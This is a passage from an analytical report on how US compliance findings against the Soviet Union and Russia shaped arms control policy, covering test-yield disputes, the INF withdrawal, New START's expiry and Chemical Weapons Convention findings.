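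In June 1988 William Burns, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told a House committee that the evidence as a whole had strengthened the charge of a Soviet violation. Asked to explain the reasoning, he said the United States called a violation likely because it could not verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt. This reasoning was mistaken, because being unable to prove compliance is not evidence of a violation.

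Later that year the two countries measured one nuclear test in Nevada and one in Kazakhstan. The American method, called CORRTEX, used an electrical cable in a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable, and scientists calculated the yield from how fast it shortened. According to press reports, CORRTEX put the Nevada explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, over the limit, while Soviet seismologists put it at 140. The State Department insisted that the explosion had conformed to the treaty. The department was probably right, since CORRTEX had a margin of error of about 30%, but it had not made the same allowance for Soviet tests.

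Hafemeister credits the measurements in Kazakhstan with changing the American position and writes that President George H. W. Bush reversed Reagan's decision in 1990. Van der Vink and Paine describe a more cautious change, in which the administration stopped alleging a "likely" violation and wrote instead, in its February 1990 compliance report, that "past evidence suggested" a number of Soviet tests had exceeded the limit.

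They agree with Hafemeister that the correction was low and that the politics were important, but they also show that the "likely" charge appeared in reports from 1985, so Reagan's decision in 1987 renewed an existing accusation. They do not mention the three-to-three split, so the evidence for it is Hafemeister's account alone. They are also not fully independent of him. They thank him for discussions, and Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that had set up its own seismic stations in Kazakhstan.

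The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *U.S. Capability to Monitor Soviet Compliance with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty* (1990) gives a less partisan account. The committee ruled out any major Soviet violation, but found the record consistent with either full compliance or a few slight breaches. It also concluded that the United States could monitor the treaty's 150-kiloton limit well enough under the new inspection rules, which the two presidents had signed that June. The Soviet Union could still test slightly above the limit without the United States being certain of it, but to hide a 300-kiloton test it would need to dig a huge cavity in secret, which would take years and cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

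The committee sought this judgement in September 1988, when it asked the Director of Central Intelligence for a formal estimate of how well the United States could monitor the treaty. It also asked the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs what level of cheating he would consider militarily significant, and the Secretary of Energy what the Soviet Union would need to carry out such cheating. The final estimate was not ready until July 1990.

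More recent American doubts concern Russian tests that may be too small or too well contained to detect from a distance. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025) quotes State Department findings that Russia may have released nuclear energy outside the test canister, which raised "compliance concerns" about Russia's duty to give notice under the treaty. The department did not call this a violation and wrote that it did not know how many such experiments, if any, Russia conducted in 2019.

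### The April 2019 report

An ongoing disagreement over the annual report became public in April 2019. The State Department posted an unclassified version on its website, removed it, and put it back the next day without explanation. Five unnamed sources in Reuters' *Dispute flares among U.S. officials over Trump administration Iran arms control report* described a clash between the department and the intelligence agencies, and within the department itself, over what they saw as a slanted treatment of Iran. Three said the report reflected a disagreement between Assistant Secretary Yleem Poblete, whose office drafted it, and her superior, Andrea Thompson. Two said Poblete had wanted to include news stories and opinion pieces.

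The unclassified text was 12 pages long, compared with 45 the year before, and contained no assessment of Russia's compliance with the INF Treaty or New START. On Iran, the department wrote that Tehran's retention of files from its old weapons programme raised "serious questions" about whether it wanted to keep the option of restarting the programme. The department added that any undeclared nuclear material Iran could not explain could violate the NPT. Reuters noted that the text omitted a judgement by American intelligence agencies and international inspectors that Iran had ended its weapons programme in 2003 and was complying with the 2015 nuclear deal.

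The Democratic chairmen of three House committees wrote to Secretary of State Mike Pompeo, comparing the report with the misuse of intelligence before the Iraq war and asking for a briefing and documents by 23 May (U.S. Congress, 2019). The department missed that deadline, according to a congressional aide cited in *U.S. State Department misses deadline to explain Iran arms control report* (Mohammed and Landay, 2019). The Week's *Top U.S. arms control official reportedly quits State Department* later cited a press report that Poblete was resigning after repeated clashes with Thompson.

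The department answered that "careful assessment of all relevant information" had informed the judgement on Iran. It said it had published the short version to meet the 15 April deadline and would publish a longer one after officials had reviewed what they could declassify. It did not address the charge of politicisation.

The explanation for the length is partly convincing. The April text promised a longer version, and the department released one on 22 August that covered Russia's INF violation, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Raises Treaty Compliance Concerns*. But the chairmen had found dozens of paragraphs in the classified annex that officials had already marked as unclassified, and the department did not need a long review to publish those. Many were similar to passages from earlier public reports.

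The critics were also right that the Iran passage was selective. It included speculation about possible violations but omitted reassuring evidence. However, it did not find Iran in violation, and the suspicion that officials were preparing a case for war was based on anonymous sources and memories of the lead-up to the Iraq war.

Conservatives have complained of the opposite bias. In 2012 the Heritage Foundation's *Annual Compliance Report* criticised the findings as unclear and blamed a State Department culture that was too quick to tolerate violations.

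### Late reports and secret findings

Other administrations have missed the deadline. The August 2005 edition mainly covered 2002 and 2003. The next came out in 2010 and covered January 2004 to December 2008. Arms Control Today's *Compliance Report Delays Continue* reported two explanations for the delays of that period. One was that the verification bureau had been occupied with Libya's disarmament. The other came from a former State Department official, who said rivals were using the missing report to reduce the bureau's influence.

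Even a report delivered on time may omit its most serious findings from the public version. In 2019 the department acknowledged that it made some findings of violation only in the top secret version. The 2025 edition also reserves some findings for classified annexes. A country's absence from the public text therefore does not show that the United States has found nothing against it.

### Who is left to do the work

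In April 2025 the State Department said that its Bureau of Arms Control, Deterrence, and Stability led compliance work. By early 2026 the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* listed Christopher Yeaw as Assistant Secretary of State for Arms Control and Nonproliferation, whereas DeSutter's title had been Assistant Secretary for Verification and Compliance. A change of name is weak evidence of what an office can do, but there is also evidence of lost funding and staff.

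The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, an analysis of New START's expiry in 2026, describes funding cuts at the State Department, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the nonproliferation office of the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency that maintains American nuclear weapons. It warns that these cuts leave the government less able to carry out a successor treaty. Arms Control Today's *The Vanishing Infrastructure of Arms Control* (December 2026) lists trained personnel, organisational routines and professional relationships among the losses.

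These cuts affect both the department that drafts compliance findings and the office that must agree to them. A smaller staff can still produce a report every April, but it may be less able to catch an error like the one in the Soviet yield estimates, which took seismologists to recognise. The head of State's verification office has also traditionally prepared the formal assessment sent to the Senate with a new treaty, as The Foreign Service Journal noted in 2009.

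The U.S. Code's *Verification of compliance* requires the Secretary of State to tell Congress about any significant degradation in the country's ability to verify an arms control agreement that has entered into force, such as the Chemical Weapons Convention, so Congress does not have to rely on outside groups for this information. The secretary would not have to report that the department had lost the people it needed to verify a treaty it had yet to negotiate.

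## How did compliance findings lead to withdrawal from the INF Treaty?

In July 2014 the State Department announced that Russia was violating the INF Treaty with a new cruise missile, and in August 2019 the United States left the treaty. The finding did not oblige any president to leave. For more than four years, under Barack Obama and then Donald Trump, American officials accused Russia of violating the treaty but said they wanted to keep it. Congress demanded reports and a military response but never required withdrawal. The 1988 resolution of ratification had almost no role in this, because the Senate had attached no condition specifying what to do if Moscow violated the treaty.

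### How Russia tested the missile

The treaty banned missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres only if they were launched from the ground, so a country could keep similar missiles on ships and aircraft. It could also test those missiles on land, but only from a fixed launcher used solely for tests.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia’s INF Treaty Violation* gives the fullest official account of how Russia exploited this exception. In November 2018 Coats said that Russia had first flown the missile, called the 9M729, well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, and had then flown it less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Either set of tests could have looked legal by itself, but together they allowed Russia to develop a missile that could fly a banned distance from a mobile launcher.

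The treaty defined a cruise missile's range as the farthest it could fly before running out of fuel, so the United States could support its accusation without observing a long flight from a mobile launcher. It did have to show that both sets of tests involved the same missile.

Russia began testing a new cruise missile in 2008. Rose Gottemoeller, the under secretary of state for arms control, told a House committee in 2015 that the United States had known about the missile since the tests began, but learned only later in the series that it was ground-launched. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* cites her testimony, as well as press reports that Russia first deployed the missile in December 2016.

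The administration had told Congress of its concerns in late 2011, five years before that deployment, even though the treaty's inspections had ended in 2001. Paul Nitze defined effective verification as detecting a violation in time and denying the other side its benefit. The United States met the first part of that definition, but denying Russia the benefit proved much harder.

### What the two sides disclosed

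The administration raised the matter with Russia in May 2013 and briefed NATO in January 2014, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. The public finding in July 2014 did not name the missile or describe any evidence. ExchangeMonitor, a trade news service, wrote that the violation centred on the R-500, a missile that American officials later ruled out. The United States gave more specific details over the next four years.

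| Date | What the United States disclosed | Russia's position at the time |
|---|---|---|
| July 2014 | Russia had a ground-launched cruise missile with a banned range | Denied it, complained about the lack of detail and accused the United States of violations |
| April 2017 | The United States had given Russia the coordinates of the tests and the names of the companies involved | Claimed not to know which missile the Americans meant |
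| November 2017 | The missile's Russian name was 9M729 | Admitted that the missile existed but denied that it could fly a banned distance |
| November 2018 | Russia had combined two types of test and deployed several battalions | Called the charge a fabrication and said a maximum-range test in 2017 had covered less than 480 kilometres |

CSIS's *US Official Identifies Missile Believed to Violate INF Treaty* records that Christopher Ford, then a National Security Council official, named the missile in a speech on 29 November 2017. Russia's change of story after that speech is fairly strong evidence against Russia. Moscow had already received the test coordinates, so its claim not to know which missile was at issue is hard to believe. The 480-kilometre figure also does not answer the charge, because it describes one flight in 2017, whereas Coats said that Russia had completed its test programme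 by 2015. Russia refused to answer questions about the fixed-launcher tests. But Russia was right that the United States had made only its conclusions public, and outsiders could not check them against tracking data or images.

Russia made three charges of its own, and the United States denied them all:

- **Target missiles.** The United States tested its missile defences against rockets built partly from old missile motors, one of which flew about 1,000 kilometres. American officials answered that the treaty allowed the use of old booster stages for research and that the targets had never carried weapons.
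- **Armed drones.** The treaty defined a cruise missile as an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle that relies on aerodynamic lift for most of its flight. Russia argued that this covered armed drones. American officials answered that a drone returns to base and can fly again.
- **Mk-41 launchers.** The United States installed missile defence interceptors in Romania in a land-based version of a launcher that fires Tomahawk cruise missiles from ships. American officials answered that the land version lacked the software and equipment to fire a Tomahawk.

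The drone charge fits the quoted definition better than the United States acknowledged, since that definition does not mention whether the vehicle returns. But the charge has little to do with the missiles that the two countries had agreed to destroy. The launcher charge was more serious because Russia could not confirm the American answer from outside the site. The Congressional Research Service thought that the United States had the better reading of the treaty but that extra steps to reassure Moscow might still help.

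### From the commission to the ultimatum

The Special Verification Commission, the treaty's forum for disputes, had not met since 2003. The United States called meetings in November 2016 and December 2017. The U.S. Department of State counted these among six expert-level meetings on the violation, in addition to more than 30 discussions with senior Russian officials. None of them persuaded Russia to admit a violation.

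In December 2017, after a review lasting most of the year, the Trump administration announced a strategy to pressure Russia. It would continue talks, restrict exports to two Russian firms that had helped develop the missile, and begin research on an American missile of the same class. The treaty permitted research but not production or flight tests. The administration promised to stop the research if Russia returned to compliance.

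Trump abandoned this approach on 20 October 2018, when he announced that the United States would leave the treaty. On 4 December, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo declared Russia in "material breach", meaning that it had violated obligations essential to the treaty's purpose, and said the United States would suspend its own obligations in 60 days unless Russia complied.

The United States and Russia met in Geneva on 15 January 2019. Russia reportedly offered to display the 9M729 and show that it could not fly a banned distance, if the United States showed that its launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. The United States refused, because inspecting the missile would not confirm how far it could fly, and insisted that Russia destroy every 9M729 missile and launcher. The technical objection was sound, but the offer was also Russia's first concrete proposal covering both the 9M729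 and the US launchers, and the United States planned no further meetings.

Russia displayed the missile's canister to foreign military attachés and reporters eight days later, without American officials present. On 2 February the United States suspended its obligations and gave six months' notice of withdrawal. Russia suspended its obligations the same day, and the American withdrawal took effect on 2 August.

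### Which steps did the law require?

The U.S. Department of State published its finding in the annual compliance report required by statute. The 2014 edition cites that statute as its authority, and the department repeated the finding each year. The commission met under the treaty, which let either party call a meeting. The suspension rested on the declaration of material breach. The withdrawal rested separately on Article XV, which let a party leave if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests, so a president could have used it without finding any violation.

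Congress added its own requirements, one in a law on aid to Ukraine and the others in annual defence authorisation acts. The U.S. Code's *Report on non-compliance by the Russian Federation of its obligations* reproduces the one in the Ukraine law.

| Law | What it required |
|---|---|
| Defence act for 2015 | A presidential report on the violation's effects and a plan to resolve it, with periodic briefings |
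| Ukraine Freedom Support Act, December 2014 | A presidential report every 90 days on whether staying in the treaty served American security, with notice of any Russian deployment |
| Defence act for 2016 | Notice to Congress about the missile's status, and a Pentagon plan for military responses |
| Defence act for 2017 | An assessment by the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of whether the treaty still served American interests |
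| Defence act for 2018 | A Pentagon programme to develop a conventional ground-launched missile of the banned range |
| Defence act for 2019 | A presidential determination of whether Russia was in material breach and whether the treaty's ban on producing and testing such missiles still bound the United States under domestic law |

The Ukraine law also called for a plan to verify that Russia had dismantled its missiles, including which sites inspectors would visit and what this would cost. Unlike New START's condition 1, it required the president to reconsider membership every three months. *Bill Would Require U.S. to Periodically Examine INF Compliance* (Jacobson and Bradley, 2014) quotes the arms control specialist Kingston Reif calling such requirements "not uncommon".

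Congress also changed its view of the treaty. In the defence act for 2015, it said that keeping the treaty in force was in America's interest. A year later it said that efforts to bring Russia back "cannot be open-ended". In the act for 2017, it withheld $10 million from the Executive Office of the President until the Pentagon made progress on military responses. In the act for 2019, it said that the United States was legally entitled to suspend the treaty.

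But Congress twice chose not to force withdrawal and left the decision to the executive. In 2017 the House voted that the ban on intermediate-range missiles would stop binding the United States under domestic law if the president found that Russia still had the missile at issue. House and Senate negotiators removed that provision. In 2018 they turned a House statement of policy on material breach into a non-binding "sense of Congress".

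### How members of Congress used the finding

Three House Republicans led by Mike Rogers of Alabama responded with a bill the day after the State Department published its finding. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Consequences for Russia's Arms Control Violations Act of 2014* (2014) would have required a $100 million missile research programme unless Obama certified by 1 October that Russia was complying and had destroyed the banned weapons. It would also have imposed sanctions if he could not certify within 180 days that Russia had stopped developing them.

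The president could not honestly have made either certification that summer, as the sponsors surely knew. In 1988, Steve Symms had proposed certifications that would have blocked the INF Treaty if they were not made. Under the Rogers bill, failure to certify would instead have triggered a missile programme and sanctions. The bill did not become law, but Congress later adopted a version of its missile programme.

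Rogers and his fellow sponsors searched the 1988 record for standards they could hold Obama to. They quoted the Foreign Relations Committee's report on the treaty, which advised that Congress should be "fully informed" of suspicious activity, that the two sides should discuss it in the commission, and that the president should propose a proportionate response if Moscow did not resolve a militarily significant case. This was close to a trigger clause, but it was only the committee's advice. The sponsors also complained, fairly, that Obama had never called the commission together, and he did not do so for another two years.

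The bill also revived a question about how to interpret the treaty. Some analysts thought that the RS-26, a Russian ballistic missile, violated the treaty too. Russia had flown it about 5,800 kilometres, beyond the treaty's upper limit of 5,500, and then twice over only about 2,050 kilometres. In 1988 the treaty's chief American negotiator had told senators that a single test beyond the limit would put a ballistic missile outside the treaty. The State Department then qualified his answer, writing in a letter that the treaty could still cover the missile if its long test used a different configuration, such as fewer warheads. Rogers's bill used almost the same words in its request that the president certify whether Russia had tested the RS-26 this way.

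The Senate had written its condition on interpretation for this kind of dispute. The condition gave the letter weight in Washington, but the letter did not show that Moscow had agreed to the interpretation it contained. The executive branch never charged Russia with a violation over the RS-26, so nobody had to settle the question.

### Was the Obama administration slow to disclose the violation?

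In February 2014, two Republican senators, Roger Wicker and Kelly Ayotte, asked whether the administration had held back its concerns to protect New START, which the Senate had approved in December 2010. The conservative Washington Free Beacon repeated the complaint about delay that July in *Russia Violates Intermediate Nuclear Missile Treaty*.

Gottemoeller's account is a reasonably good answer to the charge about New START. Russia could legally test a naval missile on land, so analysts needed evidence from several tests before they could tell that this missile was meant for a mobile launcher. No public evidence shows that analysts had reached that conclusion by the end of 2010.

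Her account does not explain what happened after 2011. Officials knew enough to warn Congress that year, yet they waited about 18 months to confront Russia and another eight to brief NATO. The State Department also issued a compliance report in 2013 without a public finding of violation, although the statute requires the unclassified text to identify compliance questions "to the maximum extent practicable", not only proven violations. The need for secrecy may have justified some of the delay, and the classified version may have included more. But the public learned of the dispute from The New York Times in January 2014, six months before the State Department published its finding.

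The findings gave critics a reason to hold hearings for years afterwards. One in December 2015 was titled *Russian Arms Control Cheating*. At another in March 2017, the U.S. House of Representatives (2017) asked witnesses whether remaining in the treaty still made sense for the United States.

### Did the violation cause the withdrawal?

On the day the withdrawal took effect, Pompeo attributed it to Russia's violation, saying that the United States would not stay in a treaty "deliberately violated by Russia" (Dahlgren, 2019, *United States Withdraws from INF Treaty*). The best evidence for his explanation is that Democratic and Republican administrations both found Russia in violation, and that Russia deployed the missile despite years of American protests. James Mattis, Trump's first defence secretary, had supported the effort to bring Russia back into compliance, but by October 2018 he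 called the situation "untenable".

The timing of the withdrawal is harder to explain by the compliance findings. General Paul Selva, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had confirmed Russia's deployment of the missile to Congress nine months before Trump chose to keep the treaty in December 2017. That month a senior State Department official called the treaty "a pillar of international security and stability". Mattis had also told senators in early 2017 that the missile would not give Russia a significant military advantage. Trump announced the withdrawal more than six weeks before Pompeo declared a material breach, so the declaration cannot have prompted the decision. Officials may have lost patience after another failed meeting in June 2018, but the Arms Control Association's *The Post-INF Treaty Crisis* describes the change in October as abrupt.

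China's missiles were a second reason for withdrawal. Trump mentioned them when he announced the decision, as the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance* notes. China was not a party to the treaty, so it could deploy any number of intermediate-range missiles. Supporters of withdrawal argued that American air bases in Asia were vulnerable and that ships had other missions, so the United States needed land-based missiles in places such as Japan, the Philippines or northern Australia.

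Opponents answered that ships and aircraft could already reach targets in China without breaking the treaty, and that Asian allies might refuse to host the missiles. By March 2019 the Pentagon had scheduled tests of two new missiles but had not talked to allies about where to put them. The United States offered to cancel its withdrawal if Russia destroyed the 9M729, which was odd if the main purpose was to compete with China. But the offer carried little risk, since Russia still denied that it had anything to destroy.

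Russia had a similar complaint about its neighbours. According to the State Department, Defence Minister Sergei Ivanov told Donald Rumsfeld in October 2004 that Russia wanted to leave the treaty, and Russia later suggested that both countries withdraw together. After the United States refused, the two governments invited other countries to join the ban, without success. China's missiles may therefore help explain the Russian violation as well as the American withdrawal.

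The evidence that officials disliked arms control before they took office mainly concerns John Bolton, who was Trump's national security adviser by October 2018 and told Moscow of the decision to withdraw. In 2014 he had co-written a newspaper article called "An Obsolete Treaty Even Before Russia Cheated". He had also argued that the United States "should see Moscow's breach as an opportunity to withdraw". The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Comment by the Information and Press Department on the US Report* (2019) presents the decision as part of a wider pattern, listing it directly after the American rejection of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran.

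Bolton's writings show that he wanted to leave the INF Treaty, but not that he persuaded Trump. His case against it was also partly about China, North Korea and Iran, which faced no such limits, so it is hard to separate from the China explanation. Most likely, the violation made withdrawal possible, and officials who already wanted new missiles used it once they had enough influence. Without the violation, Trump would have struggled to win NATO's support. If only the violation had mattered, the December 2017 strategy might have lasted longer.

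### The case for staying, and the allies

Some critics of Russia wanted the United States to stay in the treaty. Stephen Rademaker, a former assistant secretary of state, told the House Armed Services Committee that Moscow might welcome an American withdrawal. Since Russia wanted to escape the treaty, he said, it alone should "pay the political and diplomatic price" of ending it. Others pointed out that Russia already had a missile to deploy and the United States did not, so ending the limits would help Russia first. They proposed keeping the treaty and pressuring Russia with missiles on ships and aircraft.

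This was a good argument against leaving in 2018, but it included no way to make Russia comply. The same approach had failed for five years, and Russia could keep deploying the missile while the treaty stopped the United States from testing a similar one. Jens Stoltenberg, NATO's secretary general, wrote that a treaty "respected by only one side" would not keep the allies safe.

NATO's members had gradually come to accept the American finding. In 2014 they called on Russia to preserve the treaty. In July 2018 they said that a violation was "the most plausible assessment", and on 4 December they concluded that the 9M729 violated the treaty. Their agreement is evidence for the finding because the United States had shared intelligence with them and many of them wanted to keep the treaty. Germany's foreign minister, Heiko Maas, supported the treaty and said that Russia should destroy the missile.

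Trump does not appear to have consulted the allies much before his announcement. According to SIPRI, European governments then persuaded him to allow the 60-day delay. In February 2019 NATO supported the suspension and said Russia would bear "sole responsibility" if the treaty ended, which met part of Rademaker's concern. The alliance also said it did not intend to deploy new land-based nuclear missiles in Europe.

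Governments outside NATO were less willing to take sides. In December 2018 the UN General Assembly rejected a Russian resolution in support of the treaty by 46 votes to 43, with 78 countries abstaining.

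## Why did findings of violation not end US membership of New START and the Chemical Weapons Convention?

In April 2018, six months before Donald Trump announced that the United States would leave the INF Treaty, his State Department certified that Russia was violating the Chemical Weapons Convention. The United States stayed in the convention. In January 2023, under Joe Biden, the department could not certify that Russia was complying with New START, but the United States stayed in that treaty until it expired three years later. The Senate had attached clauses to both agreements, but not to the INF Treaty, that were meant to trigger a formal review of American membership. Neither clause appears to have led to such a review.

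### Refused inspections and meetings

The United States and Russia had agreed to pause New START inspections at the start of the pandemic. *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023), in the *American Journal of International Law*, recounts how the pause led to a violation. The United States decided in June 2022 not to renew the pause, and on 8 August it gave notice that it intended to inspect. Within a day Russia declared all its facilities temporarily exempt, citing a clause in the treaty's protocol. It complained that American travel and visa restrictions kept its inspectors out of the United States.

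The State Department answered that the clause was for specific problems at specific sites, and that Russia had named none. It also said that Russian inspectors could fly to the United States on commercial or authorised inspection aircraft. In November Russia called off a session of the Bilateral Consultative Commission, the treaty's forum for disputes, four days before it was due to begin, and then refused to set a new date. This made Russia's complaint about travel harder to believe, because a government that mainly wanted visas for its inspectors would have had good reason to attend. Russian officials blamed the state of relations with Washington and American support for Ukraine.

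The department had certified Russian compliance for a decade, but on 31 January 2023 it told Congress that it could no longer do so. It found that Russia had broken its obligations to allow inspections and to convene the commission.

Three weeks later President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation in the treaty, though not withdrawing. The Russian foreign ministry accused the United States of a material breach and of trying to inflict a "strategic defeat" on Russia. But it promised to respect the treaty's numerical limits and to keep giving notice of ballistic missile launches.

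The United States called Russia's suspension legally invalid and therefore considered each notification Russia failed to send a further breach. It then withheld much of the same information from Russia. In March it stopped sending its twice-yearly data, and on 1 June it stopped most routine notifications. Officials described these steps as countermeasures, which international law permits if they are proportionate, reversible and meant to bring the other party back into compliance. The United States still published its totals in May, including 1,419 deployed warheads.

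Countermeasures made it easier for the United States to stay in New START. Russia was withholding information, and the United States could do the same without exceeding any limit on weapons. It could not respond in kind under the INF Treaty, which prohibited it from testing a missile like Russia's.

### What the reports found about warheads

The department treated Russia's refusal of inspections separately from whether Russia had exceeded the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads. In January 2023 it wrote that it had less confidence in Russia's declarations, but that this was "not a determination of noncompliance". *If Arms Control Collapses, US and Russian Strategic Nuclear Arsenals Could Double* (Korda 2023), a Federation of American Scientists analysis, also quotes the department's judgement that Russia was probably under the limit at the end of 2022. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine,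 the department thought that any excess earlier that year was not militarily significant.

The January 2024 report repeated the finding on inspections. A year later, the U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) expanded the list of broken obligations to five: inspections, commission meetings, notifications, data updates and talks on exchanging missile-test telemetry. The department had also become less sure that Russia was keeping to the warhead limit. It had high confidence that Russia had not engaged in any large-scale activity above the limits in 2024, but it could not determine that Russia had complied all year. It thought that Russia "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small number" at times, and called this a serious compliance concern.

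Russia's last declaration explains why the department was so cautious. On 1 September 2022 Russia reported 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit. Warheads stop counting when their missile goes into storage or their submarine goes in for long maintenance, and they count again when the missile returns to service. Russia could therefore have exceeded the limit by returning one multi-warhead missile to service before taking another out. That would have been a violation, but little evidence that Russia planned to break out of the treaty.

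The United States could not easily detect such a small excess without inspectors. The Deep Cuts Commission's *The Uncertain Future of New START* (2023) judged that each country could probably count the other's missiles, launchers and bombers with fairly high confidence, but would become less sure about warheads over time. The State Department agreed that satellites and other national technical means could not replace the treaty's data and inspections. It added that even full inspections would not have removed all doubt about Russia's exact total.

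This made the monitoring certification under condition 2 harder to justify. A president could still have argued that effective monitoring means detecting large violations in time, and cited the department's high confidence about large-scale activity. But senators would have learned little from a certification made on that basis about whether Russia was obeying the 1,550 limit.

The report on 2025 was due by 31 January 2026, five days before the treaty expired. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control*, dated 26 February 2026, cites no such report later than the one from January 2025. This suggests that the department had not published another, although it may have sent Congress a classified version.

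### Did condition 1 apply?

Condition 1 applies only if the president determines that a violation threatens American security. In 2023 and 2025 the department said that Russia's noncompliance did not threaten it. Biden therefore had no duty to consult the Senate or report on whether to stay in the treaty, and the 2025 report mentions neither step. The United States did propose an emergency session of the commission in March 2023, which Russia promptly rejected.

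The president could leave this judgement in the annual report to officials. In November 2011 Barack Obama gave the secretary of state the authority to submit the report, and the secretary passed that authority to an under secretary the following month.

The use of condition 1 depended on the test of whether Russia's conduct threatened American security. Korda distinguishes a finding of "noncompliance", which he calls serious but informal, from a formal determination of a "violation". This distinction does not explain why condition 1 went unused, because by 2025 the department was calling Russia's conduct a violation throughout its report.

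The department's answer was reasonable for a few extra warheads. Korda cites a 2012 study by the Defense Department and the Director of National Intelligence, which concluded, much as Robert Gates had in 2010, that even a Russian force well above the limits would have "little to no effect" on America's ability to retaliate. If that is right, hardly any breach of the warhead limit could satisfy condition 1, so a president would almost never have to act under it.

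The loss of inspections was harder to dismiss. A State Department spokesperson, quoted by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2024), said that Russia's refusal to allow them "threatens the viability of US-Russian nuclear arms control". The administration thus held that Russia was endangering arms control but not American security. Those positions are consistent, but a president who wanted to leave the treaty could have cited the same facts as a threat to American security.

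### How critics used the findings

House Republicans had asked Secretary of State Antony Blinken to report by 31 January 2023 on whether Russia was violating New START. According to DefenceTalk's *US says Russia not complying with last remaining nuclear treaty*, a group of Republicans active on defence responded to the finding by accusing Biden of having "naively" extended the treaty in 2021. They urged him to have the Pentagon prepare for a future without the treaty's limits.

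Mike Rogers, who had sponsored the 2014 bill on INF violations and now chaired the House Armed Services Committee, said the military should assume that Russia "has or will be breaching New START caps". Korda objected that the department had made no finding against Russia on warheads. That was true of the 2023 report, but Rogers's assumption looked more plausible two years later, when the department acknowledged that Russia might have slightly exceeded the limit.

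James Risch and Roger Wicker were two of the five Republicans who dissented from the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's 2010 report on New START. Risch presented the finding as part of a long pattern in a statement in the committee's *Russian Noncompliance with New START Treaty a Surprise to No One*. In February 2026 Wicker, by then chairman of the Armed Services Committee, dismissed the treaty as a product of "a bygone era" in Bloomberg Government's *End of US-Russia Nuclear Pact Inspires Limits on New Weapons* (2026). His complaint was more about its age than about Russian cheating.

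Two House Republicans, Brian Mast and Keith Self, made the fullest use of the findings in a letter to Secretary of State Marco Rubio three weeks before New START expired (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2026). They wrote that Russia had "repeatedly and blatantly violated" the treaty and that it no longer advanced meaningful arms control. They compared it to the INF Treaty as a weak agreement that had offered false safety.

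The evidence on inspections was sound, but the claim that four new Russian weapons fell outside the treaty was wrong about two of them. The Congressional Research Service notes that Russia had brought its new heavy missile and its hypersonic glide vehicle under New START. The other two, a nuclear-powered cruise missile and an underwater drone, did remain outside, but developing them did not violate any treaty limit.

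### Expiry without a replacement

The two governments had already used the only extension New START allowed. In September 2025 Putin proposed that both countries keep to the central limits for another year after the treaty ended. Trump said this sounded "like a good idea", but told The New York Times in January 2026, "If it expires, it expires." The United States never formally replied, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*.

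New START expired on 5 February 2026. That day Trump called for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" instead of an extension. Six days later Russian officials said that Russia would respect the old limits as long as the United States did. Lewis and Stein discussed a press report that American and Russian negotiators had informally agreed to observe the limits for six months. They pointed out that such a deal would have no inspections and no agreed definition of a deployed weapon, so either country could do largely as it pleased.

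Talks on a successor to New START had not begun by late September, when the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said they should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026). On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and announced a three-way dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set out no steps towards limiting their arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

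China is one obstacle to replacing New START. American officials want it included because the Pentagon expects it to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. Trump says the Chinese have asked whether the United States would cut 2,000 of its own weapons in return. Russia and the United States also disagree about what a new treaty should cover. The United States wants to include Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons, which New START left out, while Russia has asked to discuss missile defences and weapons in space.

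The Senate's reporting requirements for New START ended when the treaty expired. *New START Has Expired. Congress's Oversight Tools Shouldn't*, from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, notes that Congress thus lost a regular source of information about Russia's arsenal and about how well the United States could monitor it.

### Findings under the chemical convention

In its unclassified condition 10 reports on the Chemical Weapons Convention, the U.S. State Department names the countries it will not certify instead of those it will. In 2017 it listed Iran, Russia and Syria as "not certified". The following year it used stronger language and certified that Russia and Syria were "in non-compliance".

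The U.S. State Department's *Condition (10)(C) Annual Report on Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)* (2024) lists four countries as non-compliant and China as a country whose compliance the United States cannot certify.

| Country | First finding | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Non-compliant, April 2018 | Nerve agent attacks in Britain in 2018 and on Aleksei Navalny in 2020; an undeclared weapons programme; riot control agents used as a weapon in Ukraine |
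| Syria | Non-compliant, April 2018 | Continuing use of chemical weapons |
| Iran | Non-compliant, November 2018 | Incomplete declarations, including of weapons sent to Libya in 1978–87; work on incapacitating drugs for offensive use |
| Burma | Non-compliant, 2019 | Undeclared past programme; failure to destroy an old mustard agent plant |
| China | Cannot certify, 2021 | Military research on toxins and on drugs such as fentanyl |

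The dates are when the department first used these formal labels. Its suspicions could be older, and it had accused Russia of incomplete declarations as early as 2003. The violations also vary greatly in seriousness. Russian agents tried to assassinate people with a nerve agent, whereas the case against Burma concerns a programme from the 1980s and buildings that are still standing.

In the April 2024 report, the department expressed concern about Ukraine's allegation that Russian troops were using chloropicrin, a toxic industrial chemical. In July 2025, the United States (2025) told the OPCW that Russia's use of chloropicrin was a clear violation. In the same statement, it referred to its determination that Sudan had used chemical weapons and urged Sudan to return to compliance.

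### The Senate resolution that condition 13 requires

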